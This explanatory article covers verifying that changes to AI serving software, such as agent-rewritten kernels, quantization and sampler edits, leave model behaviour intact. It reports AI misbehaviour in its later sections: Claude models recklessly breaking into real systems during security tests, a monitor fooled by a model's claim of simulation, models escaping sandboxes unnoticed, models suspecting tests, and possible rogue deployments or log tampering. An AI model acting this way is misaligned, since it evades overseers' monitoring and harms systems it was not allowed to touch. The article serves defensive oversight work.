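In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company traces the problem to three faults in its serving software:

| Fault | Began | First fix | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers configured for million-token prompts | August 5 | September 4 | A routing error |
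| Very unlikely tokens got high probabilities, which put Thai characters into English answers | August 25 | September 2 | A misconfiguration involving a speed optimization on Google's TPU chips |
| The most likely token sometimes dropped out of consideration | August 26 | September 4 | A compiler bug in a fast method for finding the likeliest tokens |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many misrouted messages because the router tends to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Opus 4 and 4.1 had problems for only 56.5 hours (Willison 2025, *Anthropic status*), but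 some Sonnet 4 users got worse answers for almost a month.

The compiler bug shows how hard it is to tell unnecessary code from code that prevents errors. Anthropic's models calculate token probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Two steps could then rank different tokens as the most likely, and the top token was sometimes dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault that made the fast method for finding likely tokens return completely wrong results for some batch sizes. An agent looking for unnecessary code could easily make the same mistake.

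Anthropic had tested these changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed measurements, and released them to small groups first. The evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Evaluations can miss damage from compression in the same way. The 4-bit Gemma kept its test score while making twice as many invalid tool calls. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

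The company now runs quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and has built tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also replaced the fast approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Does a safety evaluation hold for a new build?

A safety evaluation tests one build, which is a set of weights with particular kernels, number formats and settings. A new kernel may round numbers differently. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from that different token.

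This happens even when nobody has changed the build, because rounding can also depend on how many requests share a batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times on the same engine. It gave 80 different answers, even though it always picked the most likely token.

If rounding only breaks near-ties between tokens at random, individual answers change but the model should misbehave about as often as before, so an evaluation remains roughly valid. Other edits push the answers in one direction. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request because a refusal is by far its most likely reply. A sampler that sometimes drops the most likely token would make the model choose something else, even though its weights and evaluation results are unchanged.

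Serving stacks can differ widely. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison of companies that served the open-weight model Kimi K2. Some reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference server, based on rough statistics about how the model called tools.

Repeating the safety evaluation after every edit takes a lot of compute and is a poor way to detect changes in rare behaviour. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 attempts, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 0.3%, so a second run with the same result can't rule out that an edit raised the rate from 0.01% to 0.2%. Comparing the new build's token choices with the old build's is a more sensitive test for changes, because every token provides some evidence, even when the model isn't doing anything dangerous. The operator can use this comparison to decide when to repeat the safety evaluation, which is still needed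 to check whether a change is harmful.

### Rerunning answers on a trusted copy

This kind of comparison is called inference verification. Karvonen and colleagues designed their version for customers who want to check an outside provider, but an operator can use it on its own servers:

1. A gateway that the agent can't edit gives each request a random seed, the number that determines all random choices in the answer. It stores the seed with the prompt, settings and answer.
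2. After the answers have gone out, the operator picks some at random.
3. A trusted copy of the model processes each prompt and answer together and calculates a score for every possible token at every position.
4. The copy adds the same random numbers as the server should have used and finds the token it would have picked.
5. The operator averages the gaps between the copy's picks and the server's tokens, and compares the average with those of builds known to work.

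Many engines sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total. At temperature *T*, which sets how strongly chance affects the choice, the gap for one token is

(score + T × random number) for the copy's pick − (score + T × random number) for the server's token.

In an invented example with *T* = 1, "cat" has a score of 2.0 and a random number of 0.1, and "dog" has a score of 1.5 and a random number of 0.9. The totals are 2.1 for "cat" and 2.4 for "dog", so "dog" wins. If the server also returned "dog", the gap is zero. If it returned "cat", the gap is 0.3, which is too large to be explained by a rounding error of a few hundredths. The method caps very large gaps so that a single outlier can't dominate the average.

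Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million output tokens for each of nine server configurations. Over 98% of tokens from correct servers exactly matched those from the trusted copy. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the method almost perfectly distinguished 4-bit weights from the original 16-bit ones within 300 output tokens. An 8-bit KV cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because it changes fewer token choices.

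The method doesn't slow the server. The trusted copy only has to run prefill on each prompt and answer, typically at three to five times the throughput of ordinary generation. For coding agents, most of the checking time goes to the long prompts. With 214-token answers, a sample of 5,000 output tokens takes about 24 requests, each with a history of some 119,000 tokens. The hardware limits Qwen-2.5-7B on an H100 to at least 4.76 seconds of prefill per request, so the sample takes at least about two minutes. If eight GPUs run the same build and the operator checks one sample per hour across all eight, the checks take about 0.4% of their total time.

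At a false-alarm rate of 1%, hourly checks would produce a false alarm about every four days. The operator can resolve most false alarms with a second, larger sample.

This method would probably have detected the two faults in Claude's token choices. It compares the answer the user received with what a correct server would have produced, so the operator doesn't have to reproduce an intermittent bug. But the sample has to include affected requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, an operator needs to sample about 375 for a 95% chance of including at least one bad answer, which takes about 16 hours at 24 per hour. The operator also has to score each request separately, since an average could hide one bad answer in 125.

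### Fingerprints and proofs

When an operator can't control the random seed, it can measure how unlikely the server's tokens are, on average, according to the trusted copy. Detecting quantization this way takes five to ten times as many tokens. The method can also fail completely, because a small change in temperature can cancel quantization's effect on that average.

An operator can also record some of the model's internal values (activations) during generation and compare them with the copy's. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores a compressed fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. At 3.6 million tokens per GPU hour, that comes to 29 MB. *TOPLOC* reports that the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false alarms.

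Karvonen and colleagues dispute part of this, arguing that *TOPLOC*'s single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantization. In their tests, with thresholds fitted to each case, *TOPLOC*'s fingerprints detected 4-bit weights from a few tokens, so the weakness seems to lie in the threshold rather than the fingerprint. Their own fingerprints, which mix the activations at random into a few numbers, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights and took up 25% to 75% less space for the same accuracy.

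Checking activations gives quicker results than checking tokens because activations differ slightly even when both versions pick the same token. But it can't confirm that the server chose its tokens correctly, because a server could generate any text, run it through the right model and produce valid activation fingerprints. Fingerprints alone would have missed a sampler that drops the most likely token, so an operator worried about edits to the whole stack needs to check the tokens too.

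Cryptographic proofs would give the strongest guarantee, but they are far too slow. One system needs about half an hour per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, so a 2,000-token answer would take around 41 days.

### Why new kernels and fewer bits make checking harder

The operator has to decide how large a difference to tolerate. Correct servers produce different results when they use different GPUs, split the model differently or run different engines. A tolerance wide enough to cover all these differences may also hide a real fault. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted results from both A100 and H200 GPUs in tests on Qwen3-30B, the basic method could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. With the same GPU type, model split and engine on both sides, it detected changes this small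 within a few thousand tokens.

Software alone can change a server's outputs as much as quantization does. On the same model, a server that used the Hugging Face library instead of vLLM differed from the trusted copy about as much as one with an 8-bit KV cache. Mixture-of-experts models such as this one can be especially noisy, because the other requests in a batch may affect which sub-networks process a token.

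An agent that keeps rewriting kernels makes checking harder, since each new kernel rounds differently. The operator can remeasure the normal variation for every build. But if it compares each build only with the last one, many small differences could add up to a large one without any comparison failing. Comparing every build with the original as well avoids this.

Quantization requires a new trusted copy too. If the operator has approved 4-bit weights, the answers will differ from those of a 16-bit copy even when everything works, and those differences could hide a bug. The trusted copy therefore needs the same 4-bit weights, which the operator should first evaluate as if they were a new model.

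Speculative decoding causes a different mismatch. Its usual acceptance rule gives every token the right probability but uses random numbers differently from ordinary sampling, so the same seed can produce a different, equally valid token. To avoid this, either the copy has to repeat the draft model's guesses as well, or the server has to use a rule that picks the same token with or without a draft. Such a rule may accept fewer guesses.

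Engineers can also remove most of the noise with kernels that give identical results at every batch size. A rerun then has to match exactly, which makes checking simple. But this works only if the server and the copy use the same chips and kernels, and it rules out optimizations that change the order of additions to suit the batch.

A perfect match shows that the answers are right, but the server could still have done other work, so the operator also has to compare the tokens it produced with the GPU hours it used.

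### Would an agent hide what it changed?

Rein (2026), in the METR post *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, finds that current AI systems are still fairly bad at concealing misbehavior and that recent incidents left clear traces in reasoning, logs and other records. But those records help only if the agent can't alter them, so Rein recommends treating the systems that record and display agents' activity as critical to security. This advice applies to any serving stack whose logging code an agent can edit.

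In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models acted recklessly and dismissed evidence that they were on the real internet, but the company found no attempt to hide anything. Anthropic's first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed a set from tests that also had internet access, and the company found the fourth incident only after discovering that set.

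Anthropic also tested its monitors on the three main incidents. The new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught them. Another set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious case because those monitors accepted Claude Mythos 5's statement that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor could just as easily accept an agent's note that a deleted function was redundant. An operator can avoid relying on the agent's explanation by running the new build and checking that every log entry still arrives.

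METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. This doesn't mean that any agent has done so, but a serving stack with freed GPU time and unreliable usage counts would be a convenient place for such a deployment.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers tended to agree, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.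 The review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor these models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads only written reasoning could therefore miss a good deal of planning.

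AISI also asked models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the many runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

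Tests before release may not be enough either, because an agent that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently on a production server. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. The operator therefore has to keep running checks on the server itself after release.

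### Who may release a change?

In November 2026, the AI cloud company Together AI launched a system in which agents rewrite kernels overnight. An engineer has to approve every change before it goes into production, however well it did in testing (Cross, 2026, *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*). The company hasn't published how its engineers review the changes. By contrast, Baseten, another inference provider, advertises a framework that can test new kernels and ship them "straight to production".

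Waiting for approval loses little work if each release contains a substantial improvement. Suppose a model stays in service for 50 days and an agent's edit makes its server 1.25 times as fast. With the edit in place from the start, the server does as much work as the old version would in 62.5 days. A one-day wait loses a quarter of what the old version does in a day, or 0.4% of the total. The agent can keep searching for improvements on a test copy during the wait.

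Reviewing every small edit separately is harder. Lee and colleagues' agents had 41 changes accepted in a day on one model, and reviewing them carefully, at half an hour each, would take an engineer more than two working days. Reviewers under that kind of pressure make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that people wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about the company's training environments as false alarms. Anthropic also uses software to review infrastructure code before it goes live, and such software could point an engineer to the few edits that touch logs or filters.

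Separate write permissions reduce what the engineer has to check. The agent can edit kernels, scheduling and settings, but only other accounts can change the filters, the logs, the trusted copy and the program that installs a new build. Anthropic has moved toward this by reducing the number of people and programs with permanent access to sensitive systems and making internal services verify each other's identity.

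The boundary rules out optimizations that cross it. For example, an independent token count brings back the duplicate tokenizing that SGLang's developers had removed. The operator can do the count after the reply has gone out, which still takes processor time but doesn't make the user wait. A filter that has to approve each action before it happens does add a delay. If it takes a tenth of a second per request, a task with 30 requests takes three seconds longer.

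A staged rollout limits the damage from whatever the earlier checks miss. In the 50-day example, running the new build on 1% of servers for a day and on 10% for another reduces the total work done by about 0.8%. Anthropic's experience shows that a staged rollout isn't enough on its own, but also suggests how to improve it. The compiler bug appeared only at some batch sizes, so the first few servers need a full load of requests. The company also struggled to connect complaints to a particular change because several had gone live within days of one another. Releasing one change at a time makes the cause easier to find, but delays later improvements.

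Meters outside the stack slow inference the least because they take no time on the GPUs. A gateway can count requests and tokens while a power meter measures the GPUs' power draw. A person or program other than the agent should recalibrate these meters after each release.

Falling behind on checks can cause far longer delays than doing them on time. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could review them. It froze all changes to the environments in production for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. In the example, a 30-day freeze that held back the 1.25-fold speedup would lose 12% of the server's work, about thirty times as much as a one-day wait for approval.
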